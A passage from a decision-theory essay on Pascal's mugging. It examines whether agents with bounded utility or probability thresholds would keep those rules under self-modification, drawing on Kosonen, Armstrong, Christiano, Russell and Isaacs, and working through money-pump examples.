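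The formula limits the utility of gains but not of losses, so the agent is still vulnerable to a mugger who makes threats. A debt of 16,000 units would have a utility of almost −9 million, while no gain can have a utility above 1. A one-in-a-billion threat of that debt would make this agent hand over 5 units, while a linear agent would ignore it. The agent needs a matching curve for losses, such as exp(*x*/*k*) − 1 when *x* is negative, which levels off at −1. With that curve, the same reasoning leads it to reject successors that give in to threats.

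### A stable agent that still pays

This agent will pay at most about *k* × *p* units for a probability *p* of an enormous prize. If *k* is 10 billion, it therefore still hands over the 5 units, as it did with the ceiling of 10 billion considered earlier.

The agent with the high bound is just as stable. By its own utility function, paying the mugger brings a net gain of about half a billionth. A successor with a *k* of 1,000 would refuse and miss this gain, so the agent has no reason to lower its bound. The stability argument works wherever the curve levels off, so an agent will keep the bound it starts with, whether that bound leads it to refuse muggers or pay them.

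Kosonen notes that even a modest bound doesn't remove the problem entirely, since the agent would always pay something for a tiny chance of getting close to its ceiling. It would not pay everything it has, although she adds that this may fail if the mugger keeps coming back with the same offer. I think that depends on whether the offers are independent. Once the agent with a *k* of 10 billion has paid one mugger, it will get close to its ceiling if he is honest, so a second promise from him is worth almost nothing. But twenty different muggers, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being honest, could take all of its 100 units.

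A very low bound has drawbacks too. With a *k* of 1,000, an agent that has 10,000 units would turn down a million if there were a one-in-10,000 risk of losing everything. A commenter on Armstrong's *Anti-Pascaline agent* (2015) worries that too low a bound would rule out gains that some people consider extremely worthwhile, such as humanity spreading across the universe. They also complain that nobody has a way to calculate where the bound should be. Self-modification doesn't help choose the bound, since each agent approves of the one it already has.

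### A bound on values and a cap on choices

So far the bound has described what the agent cares about. A designer might instead build an agent that values every unit equally but has a cap in its decision procedure, so that it must treat any total above 1,000 units as 1,000 when comparing options. This agent also refuses the mugger. Whether it would keep the cap depends on how it evaluates changes to itself.

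Suppose the cap applies only to ordinary choices, and the agent uses its underlying values when it edits its code. It then removes the cap, for the same reason that the unbounded agent in the previous section declined to adopt one, and pays the mugger. It would even give up hundreds of units for the chance to do so. If the cap also applies to edits, the agent will keep it. But then its supposed concern for units beyond the cap never affects what it does, and it is hard to see why we should count that concern among its values.

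The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar objection in the comments on *Anti-Pascaline agent*, in which Armstrong proposed clipping utility at a point that depends on the agent's policy. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of utility for a one-in-2-million chance of an outcome with a stated utility of 4 million. That chance is worth 2 units in expectation, but with a suitable setting Armstrong's agent refuses the trade. Christiano argued that an agent that refuses values the outcome at less than 2 million, since utility is supposed to represent exactly such trade-offs. Designers who want this adjustment either distrust the agent's probabilities or started with a utility function that never represented their values. In the second case, they should build an agent that maximises what they do value.

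Armstrong replied that some people believe in unbounded utility and cannot find a flaw in the mugger's argument, but still don't want to pay. He thinks people have desires, moral sentiments, and preferences about those preferences, rather than utility functions. One such higher-level preference is to treat the happiness of similar beings similarly, which in his view leads directly to unbounded utility. Christiano answered that anyone who really had an unbounded utility function would be horrified to pass up a massive gain just because it was improbable.

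I find Christiano's argument convincing for an agent whose utility function is already settled. Armstrong has a point about people who are still deciding what function to give an agent, because their reluctance to pay the mugger is also evidence about their values. But if they conclude that their values are bounded, they should put the bound in the utility function itself, because an agent with an unbounded function and a separate cap might remove the cap.

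A cap can also be unstable because it moves. Suppose an agent counts no gain as more than 1,000 units, measured from whatever it has when it makes the choice. Tonight it will receive 1,000 units, and tomorrow it can bet on a coin toss that would win it 500 or lose it 100. Today it gives no weight to gains beyond the first 1,000, so it wants to refuse the bet. Tomorrow it will measure from its new position and accept. It would therefore give up something today to bind itself to refusing. The agent with the exponential function avoids this problem because its curve doesn't move when the agent gets richer.

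### Better for no one

A bound is harder to defend if the agent cares about everyone's welfare. On an additive view such as total utilitarianism, one population is better than another if it contains more total well-being. There may be no limit to how many people could exist, so a mugger can justify any demand by promising to help enough orphans. The agent can avoid this by putting total well-being through a curve like the one above. Kosonen shows that it will then violate *ex ante Pareto*, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives everyone at least as good a prospect and gives someone a better one.

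Here is her argument with numbers filled in. The agent evaluates total well-being *W* as 1 − exp(−*W*/10) and chooses between two options for Alice. "Safe" gives her a well-being of 10. "Risky" gives her 5 or 16 on a fair coin toss, for an average of 10.5. If Alice is neutral about risks to her own well-being, she prefers Risky. The agent scores Safe at 0.632 and Risky at 0.596, so it chooses Safe.

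Kosonen's second case addresses the objection that Alice should be as cautious about her own well-being as the agent is about the total. In this case, Risky gives Alice 5 or 25, so she prefers it even if she uses the agent's curve. Ten other people will each have a well-being of 10 if Alice would win the toss and 0 if she would lose, whichever option the agent chooses. Alice's possible gain of 15 would come on top of a total of 110, where it increases the agent's utility by only 0.000013. Her possible loss of 5 would come out of a total of 10, where it reduces the agent's utility by 0.239. The agent therefore chooses Safe, which is worse for Alice and no better for anybody else.

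Kosonen also argues that, in general, if the agent's utility is bounded above and below, such violations must occur whatever people's attitudes to risk. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if individual and overall preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and overall preferences respect the Pareto principle, then overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. An agent whose utility is a bounded function of the total rejects that conclusion, so it must also reject one of the premises.

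Once the eleven people affected know which of them is Alice, she would want the agent to use a different rule and the other ten would not mind. If none of them knew who would be Alice, all eleven would prefer a rule that chose Risky, since each would have a chance of benefiting. But the agent would keep its rule over their unanimous objection, because it would score a successor that took Risky about 0.12 lower than itself. An agent that changed its rule because of the objection would not have been evaluating outcomes by total well-being alone.

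If the eleven people could rewrite the agent, they might replace its rule with a sum of their individual utilities. That sum has no ceiling if the population can grow without limit, so the new agent would be vulnerable to the mugger with the orphans. The eleven wouldn't necessarily all agree to pay him, because whoever had to provide the money would expect to lose by it.

A defender of bounded utility can say that the agent is right to consider the circumstances in which Alice would gain or lose. She would lose if everyone else had a neutral life and gain if things were already going well. We accept similar reasoning when someone buys insurance. But the other people may have nothing to do with Alice, and may even be long dead. In another of Kosonen's cases, the agent can create many happy lives if humanity's past was great, which is likely, or a few happy lives if its past was mediocre, which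 is unlikely. If a great past would already bring utility close to the agent's upper bound, the agent may choose the smaller, less likely benefit.

The exponential curve partly avoids this problem. Adding a fixed amount of past well-being multiplies every difference between the agent's options by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. The past matters only if it is correlated with the payoffs, as in Kosonen's case. No curve with both a ceiling and a floor has this property, so the past must affect an agent's choices more often if the agent is also protected against threats.

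Other defences challenge the Pareto principle. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we designate that person, so the principle gives inconsistent results unless we restrict which descriptions are acceptable. That is a reason to be careful with the principle, but the Alice case seems to need only her name to designate her.

Kosonen also argues that probability thresholds violate the principle. Suppose someone fires a gun into the air to entertain a crowd. Each person enjoys a moment of excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit, but somebody probably will be. If each person's tiny risk is ignored, firing is better for everyone beforehand, although it is clearly wrong overall. The Pareto principle is therefore no reason to prefer a threshold to a bound. The dispute doesn't matter to an agent that cares only about what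 happens to itself.

### Why unbounded utility is less stable

Given these costs, we might reconsider unbounded utility. It was stable in the earlier example, where every expected utility was finite. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes what happens when an expected utility is not finite.

Lin values every dollar equally and has a ticket, A, for a St. Petersburg game with prizes starting at $2. The ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum. Someone in Long Beach offers her $100 plus ticket B, which is for the same game with a different coin, in exchange for A. The round trip costs $50. Lin prefers B plus $50 to A, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid out $16. She still values A above any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer, as she would have done whatever B had paid.

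Sophisticated choice would protect Lin here, because she would predict her change of mind and stay at home. Russell and Isaacs therefore offer a variant in which the seller comes to her. Lin will learn what A has paid and can then swap it for B at a cost of $100. She knows that whatever finite amount A turns out to be worth, she will want to swap. She now prefers A minus $50 to B minus $100, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. If she could bind herself to keep A, she would save the $50.

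An agent with the bounded function and a *k* of 1,000 would value either ticket at about $10. In the first story, it would go to Long Beach, learn that B had paid $16, and accept $116 for its ticket.

Lin violates *Countable Independence*. Suppose each gamble on one list is at least as good as the corresponding gamble on another. If we mix the gambles on each list using the same probabilities, the first mixture should be at least as good as the second, and strictly better if any gamble with positive probability is strictly better than its counterpart. Ordinary Independence requires this only for finite lists. Lin prefers A to every possible outcome of B, so Countable Independence requires her to prefer A to B, but it also requires her to prefer B to A, because she prefers B to every possible outcome of A.

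Lin therefore has a motive to modify herself, but not to bound her utility. The bounded agent would sell a St. Petersburg ticket for $11, which Lin would consider a terrible mistake. If she chooses a successor by her present preferences, she will want one that values money as she does but cannot reverse certain plans, and that successor would still pay the mugger.

Russell and Isaacs are careful to say that bounded utility is sufficient to avoid Lin's trouble but not necessary. Their example is Maggie, who finds a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, in comparison with staying at home. She satisfies Countable Independence, although no real-valued utility function can represent her preferences. Using a theorem from Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, they show that the agents who satisfy it are exactly those who rank gambles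 by a list of bounded utilities, looking at a later entry only when the earlier ones tie. (The result assumes Completeness and Transitivity, and the list may be infinitely long.)

Maggie's preferences avoid the inconsistency in Lin's, but they make her easier to mug. She would give up a certain trip to the park for any chance of the aquarium, however small. If a mugger could offer something from the top of her list, she would give him any amount of anything lower down.

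It is less clear how often an unbounded agent would meet Lin's problem. In *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, Wakker (1993) drops the usual restriction to bounded utility by using a different continuity condition, which accommodates any distribution with a finite average. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) considers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes and argues that expected-utility maximisers with foresight avoid exploitation even in infinite series of trades.

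Lin's tickets fall outside both settings, but an agent can easily have to consider a St. Petersburg game. In one of Kosonen's cases, the mugger promises to rescue a number of orphans drawn from a St. Petersburg distribution. If the agent gives his promise any nonzero credence, the expected value of paying is infinite. Christiano claims more generally that unbounded utility leaves the value of every realistic option undefined.

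Russell and Isaacs are not sure that we should give up such preferences. They discuss Methuselah, who prefers any nonzero chance of extra life to a certain dollar, provided the number of extra years is large enough. This sounds sensible, but he can get into the same trouble as Lin. They also discuss the philosopher Vann McGee's complaint that an agent with bounded utility must prefer a Snickers bar today to a thousand years of happiness that start far enough in the future.

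### Infinitely many choices

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne present the Methuselah case in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003). They want to keep unbounded utility and call a ban on it part of a "craven line of retreat". They argue that rational agents can suffer sure losses in infinite cases because they cannot bind themselves.

In one of their examples, Ivan will toss a coin until it lands tails, and he offers Bill an infinite series of bets on when that will happen. The first wins $3 if tails comes on the first toss. The second loses $4 if tails comes on the first toss and wins $9 if it comes on the second. The third loses $10 if tails comes on the second toss and wins $21 if it comes on the third. The stakes roughly double each time, and every bet has a positive expected value. But if Bill takes all of them, he is certain to lose $1, because whenever tails comes, he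 wins one bet and loses a dollar more than that on the next.

If Bill takes only the first *n* bets, his expected gain is 2 − 1/2ⁿ dollars, which is $1.50 for one bet, $1.75 for two, and almost $2 for ten. No finite number of bets is best, but taking any finite number is better than taking them all. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Bill should choose among complete sets of bets and need not accept every bet that looks good on its own. When the choices come one after another, he may need to bind himself to stop.

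A bounded agent would be safe from Ivan, because at large enough stakes, winning and losing would matter about equally and losing would be twice as likely. But it is not safe from every infinite series of choices. In the paper's best-known puzzle, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve decide whether to take each one in turn. If she takes finitely many, she keeps them and stays in the Garden, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled. If the whole apple is worth 1 to her and the Garden is worth 10, her utility is bounded. Yet if she is sure that taking one piece will not affect her other choices, she always does better to take it, and she ends up expelled.

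If Eve could bind herself to take the first million pieces and no more, she would. This gives her a reason to remove her later opportunities to choose, but not to abandon her bounded utility function. The binding has to be perfect, because even an independent one-in-10-million chance of taking each further piece by accident would make her almost certain to take infinitely many. The problem would not arise in the discounted model that Everitt and colleagues used for their stability theorem, because rewards come at particular steps and no finite number of steps makes Eve liable to expulsion.

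Russell and Isaacs accept that an agent may be blameless when every available strategy is worse than some other, as in Eve's case. But Lin had only a few strategies, and she chose one that was certain to turn out worse than another, which was not itself certain to turn out worse than any of the rest. Arntzenius and colleagues could still say that each of her choices was rational when she made it, and that she merely lacked control over her later self. Russell and Isaacs answer that this defence would also excuse violations of ordinary Independence.

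Whether Lin is rational matters less here than what she would do if she could edit herself. Both papers conclude that she would benefit from binding herself.

### An agent unsure of its own bound

An agent may not know whether its utility is bounded. In the discussion of *Anti-Pascaline agent*, one commenter says he would not pay $100 for a one-in-a-googolplex chance of anything, and concludes that his utility must be bounded. Another replies that people sometimes discover they care a great deal about something they had ignored, as when someone becomes a vegan for ethical reasons.

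Suppose the agent gives some credence to having linear utility and the rest to having utility bounded at 1,000, and that small sums have the same value under both hypotheses. If it averages over them, paying the mugger gains 995 if its utility is linear and loses about 5 if it is bounded, so the agent pays when its credence in linear utility is above about one in 200. With a lower credence, it would refuse this offer, but the mugger could make a larger one. An average that gives any fixed positive weight to an unbounded function is unbounded, so being nearly certain that it has a bound gives the agent almost no protection.

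An agent that is certain its utility is bounded can still be mugged if it doesn't know where the bound is. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that the bound is 1,000 and gives the remaining 1 per cent to a bound of a trillion. The average bound is then about 10 billion, and the agent pays the mugger. If it instead gives a probability of 1/2 to a bound of 1,000, 1/4 to 2,000, 1/8 to 4,000, and so on, the average is infinite, as in the St. Petersburg game.

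The agent could act on the hypothesis it finds most probable instead of averaging. If that is the bounded one, it refuses the mugger. But it then has a reason to stop itself from changing its mind, since a successor that came to believe in linear utility would pay. Christiano advises against extreme and irreversible actions based on a simple model of one's values, and locking in such a model seems to be an action of that kind. If the agent leaves the question open, though, the mugger only has to persuade it that linear utility is the more probable hypothesis.

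## A probability threshold applied to each decision separately

A bounded agent keeps its bound because its later self will judge outcomes just as it does now. The later self of an agent with a probability threshold may not, because probabilities change as events unfold, and an outcome the agent now ignores as too unlikely may later rise above the threshold.

The level of the threshold also matters a great deal. Kosonen collects several proposals. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a man of 56 will die within a day. Condorcet suggested one in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who thinks people may set their own thresholds, puts his at about one in 2 quadrillion, because he ignores the chance that a fair coin will land tails fifty times in a row. An agent using Monton's threshold would ignore the one-in-10-quadrillion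 chance in Bostrom's story but would pay for a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion units. In most of the examples below, the agent has unbounded utility and ignores anything with a probability below 0.001.

### A choice the agent pays to avoid

Suppose this agent can choose between 100 units for certain and a 0.4 chance of 1,000 units. The gamble has an expected utility of 400, and its probability is far above the threshold, so the agent prefers it. Now suppose the agent gets the option it picked only if an event with probability 0.002 happens, and otherwise gets nothing.

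| Option | Chance of the prize | Score with the threshold | Ordinary expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units if the event happens | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The gamble if the event happens | 0.0008 | 0 | 0.8 |

The agent now prefers the 100 units, because the gamble's chance of success has dropped below the threshold. This violates Independence, since the only change was to give both options the same large chance of yielding nothing.

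Kosonen turns this reversal into the Independence Money Pump, using a decision tree that Gustafsson described earlier in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*. With the numbers above, the pump works as follows, and the agent knows all of it in advance.

1. At the first node, the agent holds a ticket that pays 100 units if the event happens. For a fee of 0.05 units, it can trade this for a ticket with the same payout and no further choices attached.
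2. The event then happens or fails to happen. If it fails to happen, both tickets pay nothing.
3. If the event happens and the agent has kept its original ticket, it reaches a second node, where it may swap the 100 units for the 0.4 chance of 1,000.

The agent works backwards. At the second node it would swap, since 400 is more than 100. Keeping the original ticket therefore amounts to a 0.0008 chance of 1,000 units, which it scores at 0. Paying the fee scores 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, so it pays. But it could have declined both offers and had the same 100-unit ticket for free. Because both tickets depend on the same event, that plan would have left it 0.05 units better off whatever happened.

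One might object that this cheaper plan was never available to the agent, because the agent knew it would swap. Kosonen replies that the pump tests the agent's preferences, so the fact that those preferences ruled out the cheaper plan does not defend them. The objection also shows why the agent would want to modify itself, since doing so could make that plan available again. Before the first node, the agent would score three possible successors as follows.

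| Successor | First node | Second node | Score with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Pays 0.05 | Does not reach it | 0.15 |
| Bound to keep the 100 units | Declines | Keeps the 100 units | 0.2 |
| Expected-utility maximiser | Declines | Swaps | 0 |

The agent chooses to bind itself, and would give up to 0.05 units to do so. It gives the lowest score to the maximiser, although the maximiser never falls for the pump. So the pump gives it no reason to drop its threshold and maximise its unbounded utility. The agent keeps the threshold and fixes its later choice according to the probabilities it sees now. (A resolute agent could plan to keep the 100 units and do so without binding itself.)

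### Binding oneself to a disaster

Keeping 100 units instead of gambling for 1,000 is at worst a little timid, but in Kosonen's negative version of the pump, the agent commits itself to something much worse.

The agent will receive 1 unit unless an event with a probability of 0.002 happens. If it happens, the agent faces a gamble with a 0.4 chance of losing a million units and a 0.6 chance of gaining 1 unit. The agent can then swap this gamble for a certain payoff of 0. Before the event, someone offers to remove this option for a fee of 0.001 units.

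Once the event has happened, the agent would certainly make the exchange, because the gamble has an expected utility of about −400,000. Before the event, a plan to keep the gamble has a 0.0008 chance of disaster, which the agent ignores, so it scores the plan at 1. A plan to make the exchange has a 0.002 chance of yielding nothing, which the agent counts, so it scores that plan at 0.998. It therefore gives up the 0.001 units to remove its option to make the exchange. If it could bind itself to keep the gamble without giving anything up, it would do that instead.

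Kosonen considers this irrational because the agent will bind itself however bad the disaster and however small the gain. She strengthens the objection with a case in which the chance of disaster at the second node is 0.49.

Deciding whether to keep a smoke alarm connected has the same structure. Suppose there is a 0.002 chance that the alarm will sound tonight, and that if it sounds there is a 0.4 chance of a fire that would kill the agent if it stayed in bed. Leaving the house would mean losing a little sleep. At bedtime, the agent ignores the 0.0008 chance of dying in a fire but counts the 0.002 chance of a disturbed night, so it disconnects the alarm.

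The agent's best reply is that the disaster has a probability of only 0.0008 when it binds itself. Anyone with its threshold would accept that risk in a single gamble for a trivial gain, and the disconnected alarm exposes it to the same risk in two stages. Kosonen acknowledges in a footnote that calling the binding irrational may just amount to calling the preference for the single gamble irrational, which would beg the question.

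The reply seems to show that the binding is not a second mistake. But it gives no reason why the probabilities at bedtime should be decisive. The chance that the alarm will sound is 0.002, which is above the threshold, so the agent cannot dismiss that situation as too unlikely. The agent also knows that, if the alarm sounded, it would accept almost any loss to undo the binding.

An earlier decision makes the difficulty worse. Suppose that a week before, the agent thinks there is only one chance in 100 that it will sleep in this house, and that its nights will otherwise be alike. The chance of a disturbed night is then 0.00002, so the agent ignores both this and the fire, and its two plans tie. Some versions of the rule that Kosonen discusses break ties by ordinary expected utility, and under these the agent would bind itself a week ahead to leave when the alarm sounds. At bedtime it would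 rather bind itself to stay, but when the alarm sounds it wants to leave. Anyone who gives this reply needs a reason to trust the judgement at bedtime over the other two.

### Looking only at the next step

A myopic agent avoids the Independence Money Pump because, at the first node, it compares a 0.002 chance of 100 units with the same chance minus a fee and declines to pay. Kosonen shows that the Reverse Independence Money Pump can exploit this agent.

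The agent now starts with the 0.0008 chance of 1,000 units, which it scores at 0. For 0.05 units, it can trade this for a 0.002 chance of 100 units. The trade raises its score to 0.15, so it accepts. If it wins the 100 units, it can exchange them for a 0.4 chance of 1,000, and it accepts again. Overall, it has paid 0.05 units for the prospect it started with. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and decline the first trade, but it would accept if it could bind itself to keep the 100 units.

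Kosonen's *Discounter's Ruin* is a more dramatic trap for the myopic agent. The threshold in this case is just below 0.01.

- The first bet gives a 0.01 chance of $10 and otherwise costs one cent.
- An agent that wins the $10 can exchange it for a 0.01 chance of $10,000, with a loss of $10 otherwise.
- An agent that wins the $10,000 can exchange it for a 0.01 chance of $10 million, with a loss of $10,000 otherwise.

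The series can continue for any finite number of bets. The myopic agent accepts every one, because each offers a large prize and a chance of winning above the threshold. After three bets its chance of ending up ahead is one in a million, and after ten it is one in 100 quintillion. The agent has effectively accepted the kind of long shot that its threshold was meant to exclude.

An agent that looked ahead would refuse the first bet because it would foresee an almost certain loss and a chance of winning too small to count. But if it could bind itself to stop after winning $10, the first bet would be worth about nine cents to it, so it would bind itself.

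The agent could avoid these bindings by first calculating the value of its second choice, then treating that value as a prize and comparing only the probability of reaching the choice with its threshold. In the original pump, the second choice is worth 400 and the agent has a 0.002 chance of reaching it. The ticket is then worth 0.8, and the agent has no reason to pay the fee. In the negative version, being tied to the gamble would be worth about −800, so the agent would keep its right to exchange. It would also leave the smoke alarm connected.

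However, this agent counts a 0.0008 chance of a prize if it comes in two stages but ignores the same chance if a single draw decides it. A mugger could exploit this by splitting his one-in-a-billion chance into three steps, in which the agent learns first whether magic exists, then whether the mugger has mastered it, and then whether he keeps his word. If the agent assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to each step, given the ones before, none of them falls below the threshold. The agent therefore counts the full trillion, values the offer at 1,000 units, and pays.

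### Paying for a tiny increase in probability

Thresholds also violate Continuity. With a threshold of 0.001, the agent values a 0.001 chance of a million units at 1,000 units, but a 0.000999999 chance at 0. It would therefore give up 900 units to swap the second chance for the first, although the swap raises its probability of winning by only one in a billion. An expected-utility maximiser would give up at most about a thousandth of a unit.

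Kosonen calls this the Continuity Money Pump, and Gustafsson calls it the Lexi-Pessimist Pump. Gustafsson describes the argument as "almost" a money-pump argument because the agent pays a fixed fee and does get something in return, though only a minute chance of receiving anything it would not have had anyway. Gustafsson concedes that the principle against such trades may be less plausible than the principle against paying for what one could keep for free. Kosonen also finds this pump less worrying than the Independence Money Pump.

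She considers giving reduced weight to probabilities just above the threshold. The agent would then pay less for this particular increase, but the seller could make up for it by offering a bigger prize. Ignoring a probability of exactly 0.001 and counting everything above it doesn't help either. The agent would avoid this violation of Continuity but would still pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small increase in probability.

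Self-modification changes nothing here because the agent makes only one choice and has no later one to constrain. It scores paying the 900 units at 100 and refusing at 0, so it would reject a successor that refused. If it thought the mugger's chance of delivering a trillion units was just under 0.001, the same preference would lead it to pay him almost a billion units to raise that chance slightly.

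### Ignoring outcomes, states or tails

Kosonen shows that ignoring unlikely *outcomes*, as the agent has done so far, causes problems even in single choices. A free ticket with a 0.0005 chance of a million units cannot leave the agent worse off, yet the agent values it no more than having no ticket. The agent also needs a rule for telling outcomes apart, because every outcome's probability falls below the threshold if we describe outcomes in enough detail. Kosonen suggests counting two outcomes as the same when the agent is indifferent between them.

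Breaking ties by ordinary expected utility gives the free ticket some value, but she has another example, with a threshold of 0.03.

| Probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Second gamble | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The second gamble is better in one column and the same in the others, but the agent prefers the first. It ignores the chance of $100 in both gambles and rescales the remaining probabilities, which gives the first a score of 5.05 and the second a score of 5.

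An agent that ignores unlikely *states* of the world gets this case right, because it disregards the same two columns for both gambles. But which states it ignores depends on which gambles it is comparing. Suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold is 0.02. Option A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2. Option B always pays $10. Option C pays $1,000 on a 1 and $1 otherwise.

Comparing A with B, the agent treats 1 and 2 as a single state with a probability of 0.02, so it counts the $1,000 and prefers A. Comparing B with C, it ignores the 1 and prefers B. Comparing C with A, it treats 1 and 2 as separate states, ignores both, and prefers the $1 from C to the nothing from A. These preferences are circular, which makes the agent vulnerable to another kind of money pump. If it instead considers all three options when dividing up the states, it chooses B. But if someone then withdraws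 C, it switches to A.

Under tail discounting, the agent orders each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and cuts off probability equal to the threshold at each end. Stochastic discounting is similar, but the agent keeps the probability of an extreme gain and values that gain only as highly as the largest gain the agent has a non-negligible chance of matching or exceeding. It treats extreme losses the same way. Both versions handle Kosonen's earlier examples correctly but still violate Independence. Agents using any of the four versions pay in the pump with the 100-unit ticket, although the highest fee they would accept varies by version.

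| Version | What the agent disregards | Highest fee, in units |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Outcomes below the threshold | 0.20 |
| State | States below the threshold | 0.12 |
| Tail | The best and worst 0.001 of the probability | 0.10 |
| Stochastic | The extra size of very unlikely gains and losses | 0.20 |

With the numbers used above, all four would also bind themselves to the gamble in the negative version.

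Kosonen notes that the rule might avoid this problem if it measures gains and losses from what the agent already has. In her example, the threshold is 0.02. Compared with the ticket it holds, the right to exchange gives the agent a 0.01 chance of being a million dollars better off and a 0.01 chance of being a dollar worse off. The agent ignores both, breaks the tie by expected utility, and keeps the right. This works only if the small loss is also too unlikely to count. In the case above, the agent has a 0.0012 chance of giving up 1 unit by making the exchange, which is likely enough to count, so it would still bind itself. Kosonen adds that an agent that is offered the ticket, rather than starting with it, has the same problem as before.

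The versions also differ in how well they protect against the mugger. Suppose the agent thinks it has a one-in-500 chance of going to heaven, which it values at a trillion units. Under tail discounting, a trillion is then no longer an extreme outcome, so the mugger's one-in-a-billion chance of providing the same amount adds about 1,000 to the agent's score, and the agent pays him. Stochastic discounting gives the same result if the agent measures total utility from a fixed zero point. If the agent instead measures utility from what it can already expect, it ignores the mugger's offer whether or not it believes in heaven.

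### The mugger after the agent has bound itself

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.002 chance that a mugger will turn up tomorrow with evidence strong enough to raise its credence in his promise of a trillion units to 0.4. If that happened, the agent would pay him 5 units. Today, however, it sees only a 0.0008 chance of gaining the trillion, which it ignores, and a 0.0012 chance of losing 5 units for nothing, which it counts, so it binds itself to refuse.

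Binding makes this agent harder to mug, but it does so by committing the agent to disregard evidence that it would find convincing when the evidence arrived. The agent makes the same kind of commitment when it disconnects the smoke alarm.

Binding can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.0005 chance of meeting an ordinary mugger, whose promise of a trillion units it would believe with a credence of one in a billion. If the mugger appeared, the agent would refuse to pay. In advance, though, it ignores both the trillion and the possible loss of 5 units, so paying and refusing tie. If ordinary expected utility breaks the tie, a commitment to pay is worth about half a unit. The agent would accept the commitment if it were free, but would reject it if it had even a trivial certain cost, because that cost would break the tie first. Kosonen reports a related warning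 from the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that using tiny probabilities as tiebreakers brings back some of the problems thresholds were meant to solve.

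## A probability threshold applied once to a whole policy

An agent that applies its threshold separately to each decision may keep changing its mind. It could instead apply the threshold once, to a complete policy, and carry out the policy that scores best. Armstrong designed the agent in *Anti-Pascaline agent* to work this way. It avoids the Independence Money Pump because its best policy there is to keep the free ticket.

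### How the agent scores a policy

Armstrong's agent has a possibly unbounded utility function and a small threshold ε. It scores every policy it could follow, including randomized ones, in four steps.

1. Using the beliefs it has at the start, it works out how likely the policy is to produce each level of utility.
2. It sets a cap at the lowest level that the policy has at most an ε chance of exceeding.
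3. It sets a floor at the highest level that the policy has at most an ε chance of falling below.
4. It counts everything above the cap as equal to the cap and everything below the floor as equal to the floor, and then takes the expected utility.

From here on, ε is 0.001 unless another value is given. Suppose the agent has 100 units and the mugger asks for 5. Refusing leaves the agent with 100 units for certain, so that policy scores 100. Paying has only a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving it with more than 95. That chance is below ε, so the cap is 95, the trillion counts as 95, and the policy scores 95. The agent refuses, and would still refuse if the mugger promised more.

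Armstrong argues that this is better than an ordinary ceiling on utility because that ceiling is an arbitrary number, whereas his cap is set at a level the policy is very unlikely to reach. But somebody still has to choose ε. The online essay *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to formally define a negligible probability and concedes that some arbitrariness remains.

Clipping the ends of the distribution solves a problem with simpler thresholds. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large number *N*. The game is clearly worth playing, but every prize is so improbable that an agent ignoring improbable prizes would ignore them all. If the agent may ignore prizes only up to a total probability of ε, it needs a way to choose which ones. Armstrong's agent takes them from both ends. If *N* is 10,000, it counts each of the ten highest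 prizes as $9,990 and each of the ten lowest as $9. These changes balance, so it values the game at $4,999.50, the ordinary expected value.

The rule closely resembles stochastic discounting, which also replaces extreme values with less extreme ones, but the two can lead to different choices. In an example from Kosonen with a threshold of 0.02, an agent with $2,000 can have another $1 for certain, or take a gamble with a 0.99 chance of winning $10 and a 0.01 chance of losing $1,000. Under the version of stochastic discounting that measures from a fixed zero, even the bad result is a gain, because the agent would still have $1,000. The possible loss therefore counts, and the agent chooses the certain dollar. Armstrong's rule has no fixed zero. It sets the floor for the gamble at $2,010, so the possible loss doesn't count and the agent takes the gamble.

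### A threshold for a short-sighted subagent

No real agent could examine every possible policy. Armstrong therefore asks what would happen if his agent, A, had to act through a subagent, B, that applies the rule to each decision separately, and A could choose only B's threshold. He shows with a series of small worlds that A may prefer a threshold for B that is lower than its own, higher or the same. A's choice is therefore not always a step towards removing the threshold and becoming an ordinary maximiser.

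In each world, B can buy coupons that pay 1 unit, or sometimes 2, with a stated probability. Each coupon costs ε², or a millionth of a unit, just enough that A avoids coupons it considers worthless.

| World | What B can buy | Chance of any prize if B buys everything | What A wants | Threshold for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | One coupon with a 0.75ε chance | 0.75ε | Buy nothing | ε |
| W3 | Two such coupons, one after the other | About 1.5ε | Buy both | Below 0.75ε |
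| W4 | With probability 1/2, one coupon with a 1.5ε chance | 0.75ε | Buy nothing | At least 1.5ε |
| W6 | A coupon with a 0.75ε chance or, equally likely, a double coupon with a 1.5ε chance | 1.125ε | Buy either | Below 0.75ε |
| W7 | A coupon with a 0.75ε chance or, equally likely, a double coupon with a 1.05ε chance | 0.9ε | Buy nothing | At least 1.05ε |

In W1, A and B agree that the coupon's chance is too small to count. In W3, B would reject each coupon for the same reason, but A sees that the two together have about a 1.5ε chance of paying, so it has to lower B's threshold. (Armstrong's summary says that W2 requires the lower threshold, but he must mean W3. In W2 there is one coupon with a 1.5ε chance, which both agents want.)

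W4 reverses the problem. Once B can buy the coupon, it sees a 1.5ε chance of winning and wants to buy. Beforehand, A sees only a 0.75ε chance of winning, because the coupon may never go on sale. A therefore raises B's threshold until B refuses.

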